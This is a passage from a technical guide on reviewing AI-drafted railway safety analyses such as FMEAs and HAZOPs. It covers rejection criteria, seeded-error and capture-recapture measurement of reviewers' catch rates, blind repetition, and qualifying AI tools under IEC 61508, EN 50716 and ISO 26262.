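Whenever the reviewer disagrees with the draft, or a colleague disagrees with the reviewer, the record needs to include both positions, the evidence and who made the decision. On the Shuttle, analysts took disputes first to the NASA subsystem manager, and then to the project manager or a control board.

The project also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. Hinsdale describes a dispute about 69 failures that could make the Shuttle's robotic arm move without a command. The specification allowed the arm two feet to stop, but the arm often worked closer than that to the orbiter or its payload. The analysts wanted the most serious rating. A board rejected this, and the analysts withdrew because they could not prove conclusively that the threat existed. That standard suits a project that wants a short list of critical items. When reviewing an AI draft,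 it is safer to keep a hazard until someone shows it can't happen.

Tests can settle some disputes, and ABS recommends adding a result to the test programme if there is reasonable uncertainty or disagreement about it. ABS also rules out using artificial signals in place of the real condition, unless the real condition would damage equipment or endanger people. The technician should therefore test the switches by letting the compressor raise the reservoir to 11 bar, which would expose a blocked pipe.

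### Step 8: sign or reject

A reviewer who has spent days on a draft will be reluctant to reject it, so the project should set the grounds for rejection in advance. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) does this for European Train Control System data by listing the items that need human review, with a reviewer, a reference and a rejection trigger for each. For test scenarios written by a language model, the reviewer is a signalling engineer and the reference is the simulator. The engineer rejects a scenario if the simulator fails to load it or a run shows something that makes no sense. A similar table for the air supply unit could look like this.

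| Item | Reviewer | Reference | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and connections | Pneumatics engineer | Piping drawing, issue C | The draft relies on a part or connection that issue C doesn't show |
| Detection | Maintenance engineer | Test procedure | The test would not reveal the failure |
| Failure probabilities | Reliability engineer | Separate calculation | The results differ, or a claim of independence has no evidence |
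| Worst hazards | Lead reviewer | List from step 2 | A hazard is missing and nobody has recorded why |
| Actions | Project manager | Action list | A high-risk failure has no workable action and no owner |

The last row reflects a recommendation in ReliaSoft's *Key Factors for Effective FMEAs* that the analysis address every high-risk failure with an effective, feasible action plan.

Under these rules, the reviewer rejects the draft's analysis of overpressure protection and can sign the rest once the corrections are made. The signature covers issue C only. When issue D arrives, someone has to find every row that depends on what changed. Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest having the software do this by linking each row to its sources and to earlier decisions, so that it can show which hazards and controls a changed requirement affects.

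### Adapting the steps to a HAZOP

An AI-drafted HAZOP needs a different coverage grid, with sections down the side and guide words across the top. ABS describes a HAZOP team defining the intention of each section before it looks for deviations, and the reviewer should also define these intentions before opening the draft. Tracing each row's cause on the drawing helps catch swaps such as "open" for "closed".

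One person checking a worksheet can't replace HAZOP meetings. A sensible compromise is to take the gaps and the entries with the worst consequences to a meeting with design, operating and maintenance staff, who discuss each section before seeing the AI's entries for it.

### Signs of a nominal review

Some reviewers will sign a draft without really checking it, and the record of changes often shows this. One sign is too few changes. At the accuracy that Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy measured for ratings, a 60-row draft with two ratings per row would have 12 to 36 wrong ratings. If the reviewer changed only two, either the tool is much more accurate than the ones they tested or the reviewer did not check the ratings.

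When checking a review of an AI draft, the kind of changes the reviewers made matters more than the number. *JFTA-Bench* describes how three students reviewed 138 AI-generated fault trees. They discarded the unsuitable ones, then standardised names, corrected AND and OR gates and repaired broken links, but rarely changed the core structure. Their checklist covered syntax, gate logic and whether the fault paths made sense. It had no item for missing branches, so the small number of structural changes isn't evidence that the trees were complete. Similarly, an FMEA change log with many spelling corrections but no added rows or changed effects is a warning that the review may have missed gaps or errors.

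Other signs are identical comments on many rows ("checked, OK"), no questions to anyone outside the office, a short list of hazards with the same wording and order as the draft, and a rushed pace. If the log shows that a reviewer finished 60 rows in 90 minutes, they spent an average of a minute and a half on each row, which is too little time to open a drawing, a test procedure and a failure record.

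None of these signs proves anything, since a good draft needs few changes and an expert may know the answers by heart. The fair response is for a second person to check ten of the accepted rows against their sources. If they find serious errors, the first review doesn't count.

### How much time to allow

ABS's guidance on reviewing an FMEA includes no time per row, so a project has to measure its own. The reviewer picks ten rows at random, checks them fully against their sources, and records the time. The allowance for the whole review, in hours, is then

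$$H = F + S + \frac{Nm}{60},$$

where $N$ is the number of rows, $m$ is the measured minutes per row, $S$ is the time set aside to search for omissions, and $F$ covers the other steps.

Suppose the ten rows take 70 minutes, so $m$ is seven. Sixty rows then take seven hours. If the reviewer sets aside four hours to search for omissions and 8.5 hours for the baseline, the short list, the coverage check, the calculations, the disagreements and the decision, the total is 19.5 hours. That is about half of the 40 hours it took to write a routine FMEA by hand in the earlier example, and it doesn't include time to correct the draft.

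The project should set $S$ first and not reduce it later, because this open-ended search is the easiest step to cut. If the schedule allows only ten hours, it is better to review the overpressure protection properly and leave the rest of the draft unsigned than to give every row half the time it needs.

### When to stop and redo the analysis by hand

The ten timed rows can also show whether the draft is worth reviewing. A reasonable rule is to stop if three or more of them have a material error, meaning a wrong cause, effect, detection or rating that would change a decision. Under this rule, reviewers would stop about 7% of the time if 10% of the rows in a long draft had such errors, and about 83% of the time if 40% did. On a project with more severe hazards, they could stop at two.

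Three other findings should stop the review whatever the sample shows:

- The tool worked from the wrong design baseline, and nobody can tell which rows this affects.
- The draft ignores a whole class of failure, such as common causes.
- The expected time for review and correction exceeds the time needed to write the analysis by hand.

If the tool's inputs were faulty, correcting them and rerunning the tool once is reasonable. Repeated runs are riskier because the reviewer may accept the first draft that contains the expected answers.

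Four of the six example rows have material errors, which would have been enough to stop the review if those rows had come up in the random sample. All four concern overpressure protection, so the project could rewrite only that part by hand and take a fresh sample from the other rows. Someone who has not read the draft should do the rewriting, because the first reviewer may now leave out the same things the AI did.

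## Measuring whether the review catches errors

A change log can show that a review was careless, but not how many errors a careful review missed. To estimate that number, a project can plant known errors in a document, compare the findings of two independent reviewers, or have someone repeat an analysis by hand without seeing the first version. All three methods tend to overestimate how well the review worked.

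### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that someone places in a document to measure how many faults reviewers catch. *Software Quality* traces the method to Harlan Mills, who described it in an IBM report in 1972. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for faults of any kind. Mills assumed that the testers find the same share of the real faults as of the seeded ones:

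$$\frac{\text{seeded faults found}}{\text{all seeded faults}} = \frac{\text{real faults found}}{\text{all real faults}}$$

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in an AI-drafted FMEA. The reviewers find 15 of them, along with 12 real errors. Their catch rate is 75%, so the draft probably had 12/0.75 = 16 real errors, and about four are left.

Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 51% would catch 15 or more of the 20 in 2.5% of trials, and reviewers with a true rate of 91% would catch 15 or fewer equally often. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 51% to 91%, and the number of real errors left could be between one and 12.

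Showing that reviewers miss very few errors takes many more seeds. If reviewers miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch all $n$ seeds is $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 59. A project therefore needs 59 seeds, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If the reviewers miss one seed, the project needs 93 in total.

An FMEA with 60 rows can't contain 59 planted errors and still resemble a normal draft. A project can instead plant two errors in each of 30 documents and pool the results. The pooled figure describes the project's review process as a whole but gives little evidence about any single review.

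### Choosing the seeds

Mills's assumption fails if the seeds are easier to find than the real errors. If the reviewers in the example caught 75% of the seeds but only half of the real errors, 12 real errors would be left instead of four. Misspelt part names and impossible pressures make poor seeds because they are easy to spot.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives a useful pattern for planting better test errors. To test AI reviewers of scientific papers, the researchers changed a number so that it contradicted a table, strengthened a claim beyond what the results supported, or reversed a conclusion but left in the text that contradicted it. They recorded the original wording next to each change. In a RAMS document, some planted errors should also be detectable only by checking a second document, as in these examples for the air supply unit.

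| Kind of error | Seeded change | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Delete the row for the compressor starting during maintenance | The maintenance procedure |
| False item | Give a low-oil switch as the means of detection | The parts list, which has no such switch |
| Wrong number | Change the test interval from a year to a month | The test procedure |
| Reversed effect | Write that a welded contactor stops the motor | The wiring diagram |
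| Unsupported claim | Change "two switches" to "two independent switches" | The piping drawing, which shows the shared pipe |

Real errors from earlier AI drafts are probably the best errors to seed, because nobody has to guess what a plausible AI error looks like. Omissions are the hardest to seed. A colleague can delete only a hazard that someone has already identified, so seeding can't test whether reviewers would find a hazard that nobody on the project has thought of.

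Seeded errors can also test an AI checker before a project relies on it. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberate logical error. The best AI reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of the papers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model checked a table of facts about published studies. The researchers had put in ten wrong publication dates, and the model accepted nine of them. It also missed swapped rows and columns, and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries.

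The checker should not know how many seeded errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models' performance with and without that information. When GPT-5.4 knew the true number of errors, its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. Knowing the number did help Claude Sonnet 4.6 identify errors, which is also a problem because real documents don't come with a count. Human reviewers shouldn't know the number either, because they may stop looking when they reach it.

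### Evidence from airport X-ray screening

Airports run the largest seeding programme with published results. Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system then shows whether it was an inserted image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more false images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in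 their score on the false images. This is good evidence that seeds can distinguish stronger searchers from weaker ones.

Scores on the false images still overstated the screeners' performance. In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than on the false images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of false images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some false images look artificial. In earlier work by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners at an international airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic.

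The study also shows how many seeds it takes to score one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images. If reviewers differ as much as screeners do, the formula gives a test with 20 seeds a reliability of 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would be chance. A RAMS project will almost never have enough seeds to rank its reviewers.

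Seeds also become less useful over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, but average scores still rose and the differences between screeners shrank. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, and the data can't separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had already recommended pooling data and using a large library of images that represent the real threats.

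### When faults are rare

Security screeners see very few real bombs, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Reviewers could miss a larger share of errors as AI drafts improve. Better drafts would still be worth having, because fewer errors could remain overall. If half of 100 rows were wrong and reviewers missed 7% of the errors, three or four would remain. If one row were wrong and they missed such errors 30% of the time, 0.3 would remain on average. But a catch rate measured on poor drafts would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in good ones. Planting errors to test reviewers can have a similar effect, because a document with 20 planted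 errors has more faults than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert. This is another reason to plant only a few errors in each document.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The size of the increase in reluctance is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

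If reluctance is also the main problem in document review, reviewers notice some odd entries but let them pass. A project could ask each reviewer to name the three weakest rows, even if all the rows seem acceptable. Laboratory results partly support this idea. Taylor and colleagues eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect returned in a later experiment, when the people who picked an item then had to decide whether it was a real target. Having a second engineer judge the three rows might avoid this, though nobody has tested it.

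Planted targets can also improve reviewers' search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added extra displays that always contained a T, and showed students where it was after they had searched, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the extra displays all contained the same one of these letters, students got no better at finding the other. A project that seeds only wrong numbers may therefore make its reviewers better at finding wrong numbers but no better at noticing omitted hazards.

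Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Unlike Becker's planted targets, the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserting test images was no more effective than having two people screen each case. A project choosing between seeded errors and a second reviewer should probably use seeded errors to measure the review and a second reviewer to improve it.

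Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every decision, probably because they were repeatedly told that no target had been there. Reviewers should therefore get their results after the whole review, with an explanation of each seeded error they missed.

All these experiments used pictures that people searched for seconds, so, as with the medical trials, the percentages don't carry over to document review.

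### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. In document review, the method needs no planted errors. Two people search the same document separately, and a third compares their findings.

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 faults, reviewer B finds 20, and 16 of these are the same.

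| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| A missed | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 20 | unknown | unknown |

B found 16 of A's 24 faults, or two-thirds. If B also found two-thirds of all the faults in the document, B's 20 faults imply a total of 30. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

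$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30.$$

Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28, so about two are left.

The formula is biased when the counts are small. Chapman's correction, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, gives 29.9 here. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated software inspections and found that this version was the best of six for deciding whether to inspect a document again. It beat the weak baseline of never reinspecting, which is the usual practice.

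Tests on real documents have been less favourable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from inspections of requirements documents and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were inaccurate and could be far too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed correcting the estimates with a factor from past experience. Briand and colleagues tried a similar correction and found that it had limits in theory and practice.

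One reason for the low estimates is that some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a document has 20 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 22 faults, 17 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of 28.5. Together the reviewers have found 27, so it predicts that one or two are left, when there are 13. Most of the faults that both reviewers find are easy ones, and this large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many faults remain.

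Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for faults of different difficulty. With two reviewers, it takes the total number of faults found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found. For the original example, this gives 28 + 12/2 = 34, so an estimated six faults remain instead of two. Both calculations use the same counts and differ only in their assumption about difficulty. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favour the jackknife but that the method needs more use in practice.

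### When one of the reviewers is an AI

Capture-recapture does not give a valid estimate of the remaining faults if one reviewer has seen the other's findings. Suppose an AI tool flags 24 real faults, and an engineer who has read the flags confirms all 24 and adds two. The estimated total is 24 × 26/24 = 26, which is the number already found. Whenever the second reviewer accepts everything on the first reviewer's list, the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining faults, however many there actually are.

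When two engineers separately review the same AI draft, both can miss hazards it leaves out, which makes an estimate based on the overlap between their findings too low. Suppose the draft has 30 faults on the page and also omits ten hazards that neither engineer thinks of, because both started from the draft. If one engineer finds 24 faults, the other finds 20, and 16 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 (24 × 20 ÷ 16). The true total is 40, so 12 faults remain unfound instead of the estimated two.

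Using a second AI model instead of a second engineer doesn't solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better models may make the problem worse.

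Two AI tools that each find 55% of defects will together find 1 − 0.45², or about 80%, only if their misses are independent. If both find the same 55%, the second tool adds nothing. Some guidance, such as *Context Engineering* (2026), gives the 80% figure but ignores the possibility of overlap.

Capture-recapture may overestimate the number of errors when an engineer and an AI system work separately, because they can be good at finding different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with experts who appraised cancer research papers. The models raised similar limitations to one another, while the experts' points differed more. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others. Capture-recapture therefore estimates 16 errors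 in total (4 × 4/1), of which seven were found. If GPT-5 had found one more of the human's errors, the estimate would have been ten (4 × 5/2). The small overlap may mean that many errors remain, or only that people and models look for different things.

A project should therefore use capture-recapture with engineers who worked separately, at least one of whom hasn't seen the AI output. It should remove false findings before counting, because they reduce the apparent overlap and inflate the estimate. It should count missing items separately from errors in what is written. A high estimate from two engineers' findings is then a good reason to search again, but a low one isn't evidence that the document is complete.

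### Repeating analyses by hand

In a blind repetition, the project picks some finished analyses at random and gives the original drawings to an engineer who has seen neither the AI draft nor the reviewed version. The engineer repeats the analysis by hand. A third person then compares the two results and checks every difference against the design. NASA's independent assessment of the Space Shuttle, described earlier, was a very large exercise of this kind.

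Suppose a project team repeats three of its 30 reviewed FMEAs. The repeats contain 50 confirmed failures that matter, of which the reviewed versions contain 44, or 88%. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 95%, and should be wider because failures from the same FMEA aren't independent. The six missing failures are often more useful than the percentage. If four involve maintenance, for example, the team knows that its reviewers overlook maintenance failures.

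The 88% means little on its own, because two engineers working without AI also disagree. The project should repeat a few analyses that engineers wrote without AI and compare the two percentages. It also has to choose the sample after the reviewers have signed, so that they can't take more care over the analyses in it.

At the earlier figure of 40 hours for a routine FMEA, three repetitions take 120 hours. If reviewing an AI draft takes 19.5 hours, the project saves up to 615 hours on 30 FMEAs, so the repetitions use about a fifth of the time saved. Organisations seldom repeat analyses voluntarily. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time. They also cite a literature review in which software inspections found only 57% of defects on average, which suggests that a second inspection would often have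 been worthwhile.

### Checking against incidents and design changes

Failures in operation eventually provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. When a part fails, someone can check whether the FMEA has a row for that failure and whether the effect, detection and likelihood in the row were right.

Catastrophic combinations of failures are too rare to check this way, as the earlier calculation for the two pressure switches showed, but single failures are common enough. For example, the AI draft rated the likelihood of the controller failing to stop the motor as "low", which would mean fewer than seven such failures a year in a fleet of 200 trains. If a reviewer accepted that rating and 20 such failures happened in the first year, the project should find out why.

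Design changes show sooner whether the review catches errors. If a designer adds a second sensing pipe because someone noticed the blockage problem during installation, the project team can check whether the signed FMEA listed that problem. If it didn't, they know before any train is in danger that the review missed a real fault.

### Risks of running these tests

The worst outcome is that a planted error stays in the live document. To prevent this, the colleague should plant the errors in a copy, mark it as a test version in the document control system, and keep a sealed list of the changes. After the review, someone transfers the real corrections to the clean original, and a second person compares the two files line by line. The seeded copy also has to stay out of any folder that an AI drafting tool searches, or the tool may retrieve the false entries as facts for the next project.

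Staff may resent a test that seems designed to catch them out. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the airport was monitoring them with false images, and reviewers should also know that errors will be seeded, though not when. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. With only 20 seeds per reviewer, individual penalties would depend largely on chance, so a RAMS project should report results for the group.

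People can also meet a target in the wrong way. Briand and colleagues warn that if a company sets a minimum number of defects per inspection, inspectors may stop once they reach it. A reviewer who wants a high score on seeds could query every row, so the project has to count false queries too. Other reviewers might look for changes in writing style instead of engineering errors, or relax once they have found what they think is the seed. Screeners may similarly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false image, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep using covert tests.

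### When to change the order of work

The project should decide what result will trigger a change before it runs any test. For example, it could act if reviewers miss five or more of 20 seeded errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors would trigger this rule by chance about 4% of the time. Those who catch 60% would trigger it 95% of the time, but those who catch 75% would do so only 59% of the time. Using 40 seeded errors and acting on eight or more misses would raise that 59% to 82% and keep false alarms at about 4%.

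A fixed standard, such as catching 90% of errors, may be higher than the project's engineers achieve without AI, so it is fairer to compare engineers reviewing an AI draft with engineers working without one. To test for missing items, the project can delete a known hazard from the AI draft and check whether the group reviewing it notices the omission, and whether a second group, working from the drawings alone, lists the hazard. To reliably detect a difference between 75% and 90%, the project would need to test each group on about 100 such hazards, so most organisations would have to pool a year or more of projects.

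The response should depend on the kind of error reviewers miss, because changing whether the AI or the reviewer goes first won't help a reviewer who never opens the drawings. These triggers are judgements, and nobody has tested them in RAMS work.

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers of AI drafts miss clearly more deleted hazards than engineers who work from the drawings | Have an engineer analyse first, or have the engineer and the AI work separately |
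| Reviewers miss mainly wrong entries on the page | Keep the order, but allow more time per row and require a source for each accepted entry |
| A blind repetition finds a hazard that could kill someone and the reviewed draft lacks it | Stop AI-first work on that type of analysis until a larger sample has been repeated |
| An incident or design change exposes a missing hazard | Repeat by hand other analyses that used the same tool and the same kind of source |
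| Repeated samples show that reviewed AI drafts contain as many real hazards as analyses done by hand | Allow AI-first work for that type of analysis, and keep sampling |

The project should also rerun the tests whenever the AI model changes, because a catch rate measured on one model's errors may not hold for another's.

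## Qualifying the tool and keeping records

Reviewers' catch rates can change with the AI model, so a project has to know which model wrote each draft and what evidence it has for relying on that model. Functional safety standards have long had rules on trusting software tools, but standards committees wrote them mainly for compilers, test programs and similar tools.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508 and EN 50716

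IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, divides offline software tools into three classes according to how a faulty tool could affect the finished software. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so a fault in it can hide a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code. EN 50716, the European railway software standard of 2023, has the same three classes.

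A project has few duties for a T1 tool. For T2 and T3, it must have a document that defines how the tool behaves and must assess how the tool could fail. For T3, it also needs evidence from successful past use, tests or both that the tool conforms to its specification. Each new version needs its own justification, but the project can reuse evidence for the old version if the new one is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults.

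An AI tool that drafts the FMEA for the air supply unit produces a table, but it can still contribute indirectly to the code, which points to T3. If the draft leaves out a failure of the controller, the software requirements may lack a check for that failure, and so may the code. A literal reading would put the tool in T1 or outside the classes, and the project would then need almost no evidence for it. The cautious choice is to treat an AI tool that drafts as T3 and one that only screens as T2.

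The T3 duties are hard to meet because nobody has specified what a correct FMEA draft contains. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, names the general lack of specified behaviour as one of the main obstacles to assuring AI. A project can write its own partial specification. For example, it can test whether the draft has a row for every item on the parts list, but not whether it has a row for every common cause, because no complete list of common causes exists.

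### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Car makers use Part 8 of ISO 26262. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists confidence in software tools among the standard's supporting requirements. The standard doesn't apply to trains, but its method suits an AI drafting tool better than the three classes do, because it starts from a particular use of the tool.

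The project first decides the tool impact (TI). The impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. It then decides the tool error detection (TD), which is its confidence that something in the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything lower. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

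- TI1 always gives TCL1.
- TI2 gives TCL1 with TD1, TCL2 with TD2, and TCL3 with TD3.

A higher TCL requires more evidence. TCL1 requires no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the project can use a record of past use, an evaluation of the vendor's development process, validation tests, or development of the tool to a safety standard. ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly for ASIL D, the strictest automotive level. Vendors don't develop general-purpose language models to a safety standard, so validation testing is the realistic option.

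An AI tool that drafts an FMEA is clearly TI2. How reliably its errors can be detected depends on the kind of error, and the classes in this table are judgements.

| Error in the draft | What could catch it | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part has no row | A program that compares the draft with the parts list | TD1 | TCL1 |
| A row names a low-oil switch that doesn't exist | A reviewer who checks each row against its source | TD2 | TCL2 |
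| A likelihood rating is too low | A reviewer who looks up the failure records | TD2 | TCL2 |
| The shared sensing pipe is missing | A separate search for omissions | TD3 | TCL3 |

The tool must meet the requirement in the most demanding row, so it needs TCL3 evidence. A project could instead limit the AI tool to extracting the parts list and have a program check the result, in which case only the first row would apply.

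### Where these rules fit badly

When a compiler passes a vendor's test, the result holds for every later user of the same version with the same settings. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one good test run is weak evidence, and the project has to repeat each test to measure the variation.

The larger problem is the second column of the table, because ISO 26262 allows later steps in the process, including human review, to count as error detection. A project could argue that a qualified engineer checks every row, claim TD1 and arrive at TCL1. It would then have no duty to test the tool, so the reviewer would not know how many errors to expect. The standard also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

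That argument also depends on the reviewer being a barrier independent of the tool, and the automation bias experiments described earlier suggest that the reviewer is not. A project team that wants to claim credit for human review should support the claim with a measured catch rate and a separate rate for omissions.

### The draft technical specification on AI tools

ISO and IEC are writing rules for AI in safety work. Their 2024 technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, describes risks and methods, including for AI systems that help design and develop safety functions. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, is to follow with requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it will cover the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". It is meant to be used with the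 existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace T1 to T3.

TS 22440-1 was still a draft in June 2026, according to slides by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a Part 2 with guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

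Annex C of Part 1 deals with AI-based software tools. The ELISA slides describe its subject as the classification and qualification of AI tools. *The Competence Shadow* adds that the annex treats an AI tool's outputs as correct or incorrect and then considers whether people can catch the incorrect ones. If that is a fair account of the draft, Annex C will have the same weak point as ISO 26262. The committee may still change the text, so a project shouldn't claim compliance with it yet. (Siddique's reference list gives the specification a different title, so it is easier to find by number.)

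### Qualifying the workflow instead

Siddique wants projects to qualify the workflow, meaning who works in what order, with which tool and how much time they have. He argues that if every row of an AI-drafted FMEA is right but the shared pipe is missing, current definitions don't count the omission as a malfunction, even though the draft makes the reviewer less likely to think of the pipe. He also argues that testing the tool alone can't show that it is safe to use, because the result depends on the order of work.

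The second argument is stronger. The first is partly a problem of specification, because a missing row is a malfunction if the project required the row. Siddique also overstates the contrast with existing standards. A TD rating already depends on the process around the tool, so ISO 26262 covers part of the workflow, but it doesn't cover how the draft affects the person who is supposed to catch its errors.

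Nobody can yet use Siddique's model to set a pass mark for qualifying a workflow, because its values are only illustrative. He also conjectures that the AI's influence on engineers is strong at first, weakens as they learn where it fails, and may grow again as they become complacent. If so, a workflow that passes its test in the second month could fail in the twelfth, even with the same tool and staff.

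Neither kind of qualification can replace the other. Testing the tool is cheap and informative where the answers are checkable, as with parts, signals and documented connections. For an open search for hazards, only a test of people and tool together is of much use. Its result should come with conditions, for example:

- FMEAs of pneumatic units only
- a hazard list written by the reviewer before opening the draft
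- at least 19.5 hours of review for 60 rows
- one named model version

If a manager cuts the review to ten hours, the qualification lapses. This condition would put into practice Siddique's point that deciding how much time to allow for analysis is itself a safety-critical decision. Without it, the review time could easily be cut, because some vendors and consultants claim that AI reduces certification effort by 60% to 80%.

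### Grading the oversight

A company with dozens of uses for language models can't run experiments on all of them. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quick way to sort the uses by grading each on two scales and reading its risk from a matrix.

The first scale is autonomy. At level 0 (assisted), the model improves what a person has written. At level 1 (guided), it makes suggestions and a person approves each one. At level 2 (supervised), it does a defined task by itself while people monitor the work. At level 3 (fully automated), people use the output without checking it. The second scale is the impact of a wrong output. The impact is low if the consequences are minor or reversible, medium if a mistake can spread into later steps, and high if the model directly influences the design or behaviour of the system.

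The matrix gives four levels of risk. Minimal-risk uses need only normal quality management and a plausibility check. Low-risk uses need continuous monitoring. Medium-risk uses need explicit validation before anyone relies on them, and a person must confirm that each result is correct and traceable. High-risk uses need comprehensive validation, a fallback and an assurance process similar to a safety case.

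An FMEA drafting tool, which Otten and colleagues don't classify, probably belongs at level 2, since they give the drafting of requirements and design documents as examples of that level. Its impact is at least medium, and arguably high for overpressure protection. The paper's nearest example, automated requirement generation, is medium risk, so a drafting tool would need validation before use even with a human reviewer. The framework is stricter here than a TCL1 claim based on human review.

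The framework is weaker for screening tools. Otten and colleagues rate a tool that checks requirements as low risk because the user approves every change and would notice a bad suggestion immediately. That reasoning holds for false flags, but not for faulty requirements that the tool overlooks.

The line between levels 2 and 3 also depends on what people do in practice. If a reviewer signs an AI draft without opening a drawing, the project is working at level 3, whatever level is written in its procedure. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation and has no way to measure how mature a use is. For now, it is most useful for deciding which uses need a proper test first.

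### A hazard analysis of the analysis tool

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that drafts STPA and then applied STPA to the tool itself, which they call meta-STPA. The controllers in the analysis were the language model, the automatic checks, the software that compares the outputs of several models, the export block and the engineer. Their control actions included generating hazards, flagging errors, overriding the block and distributing the report.

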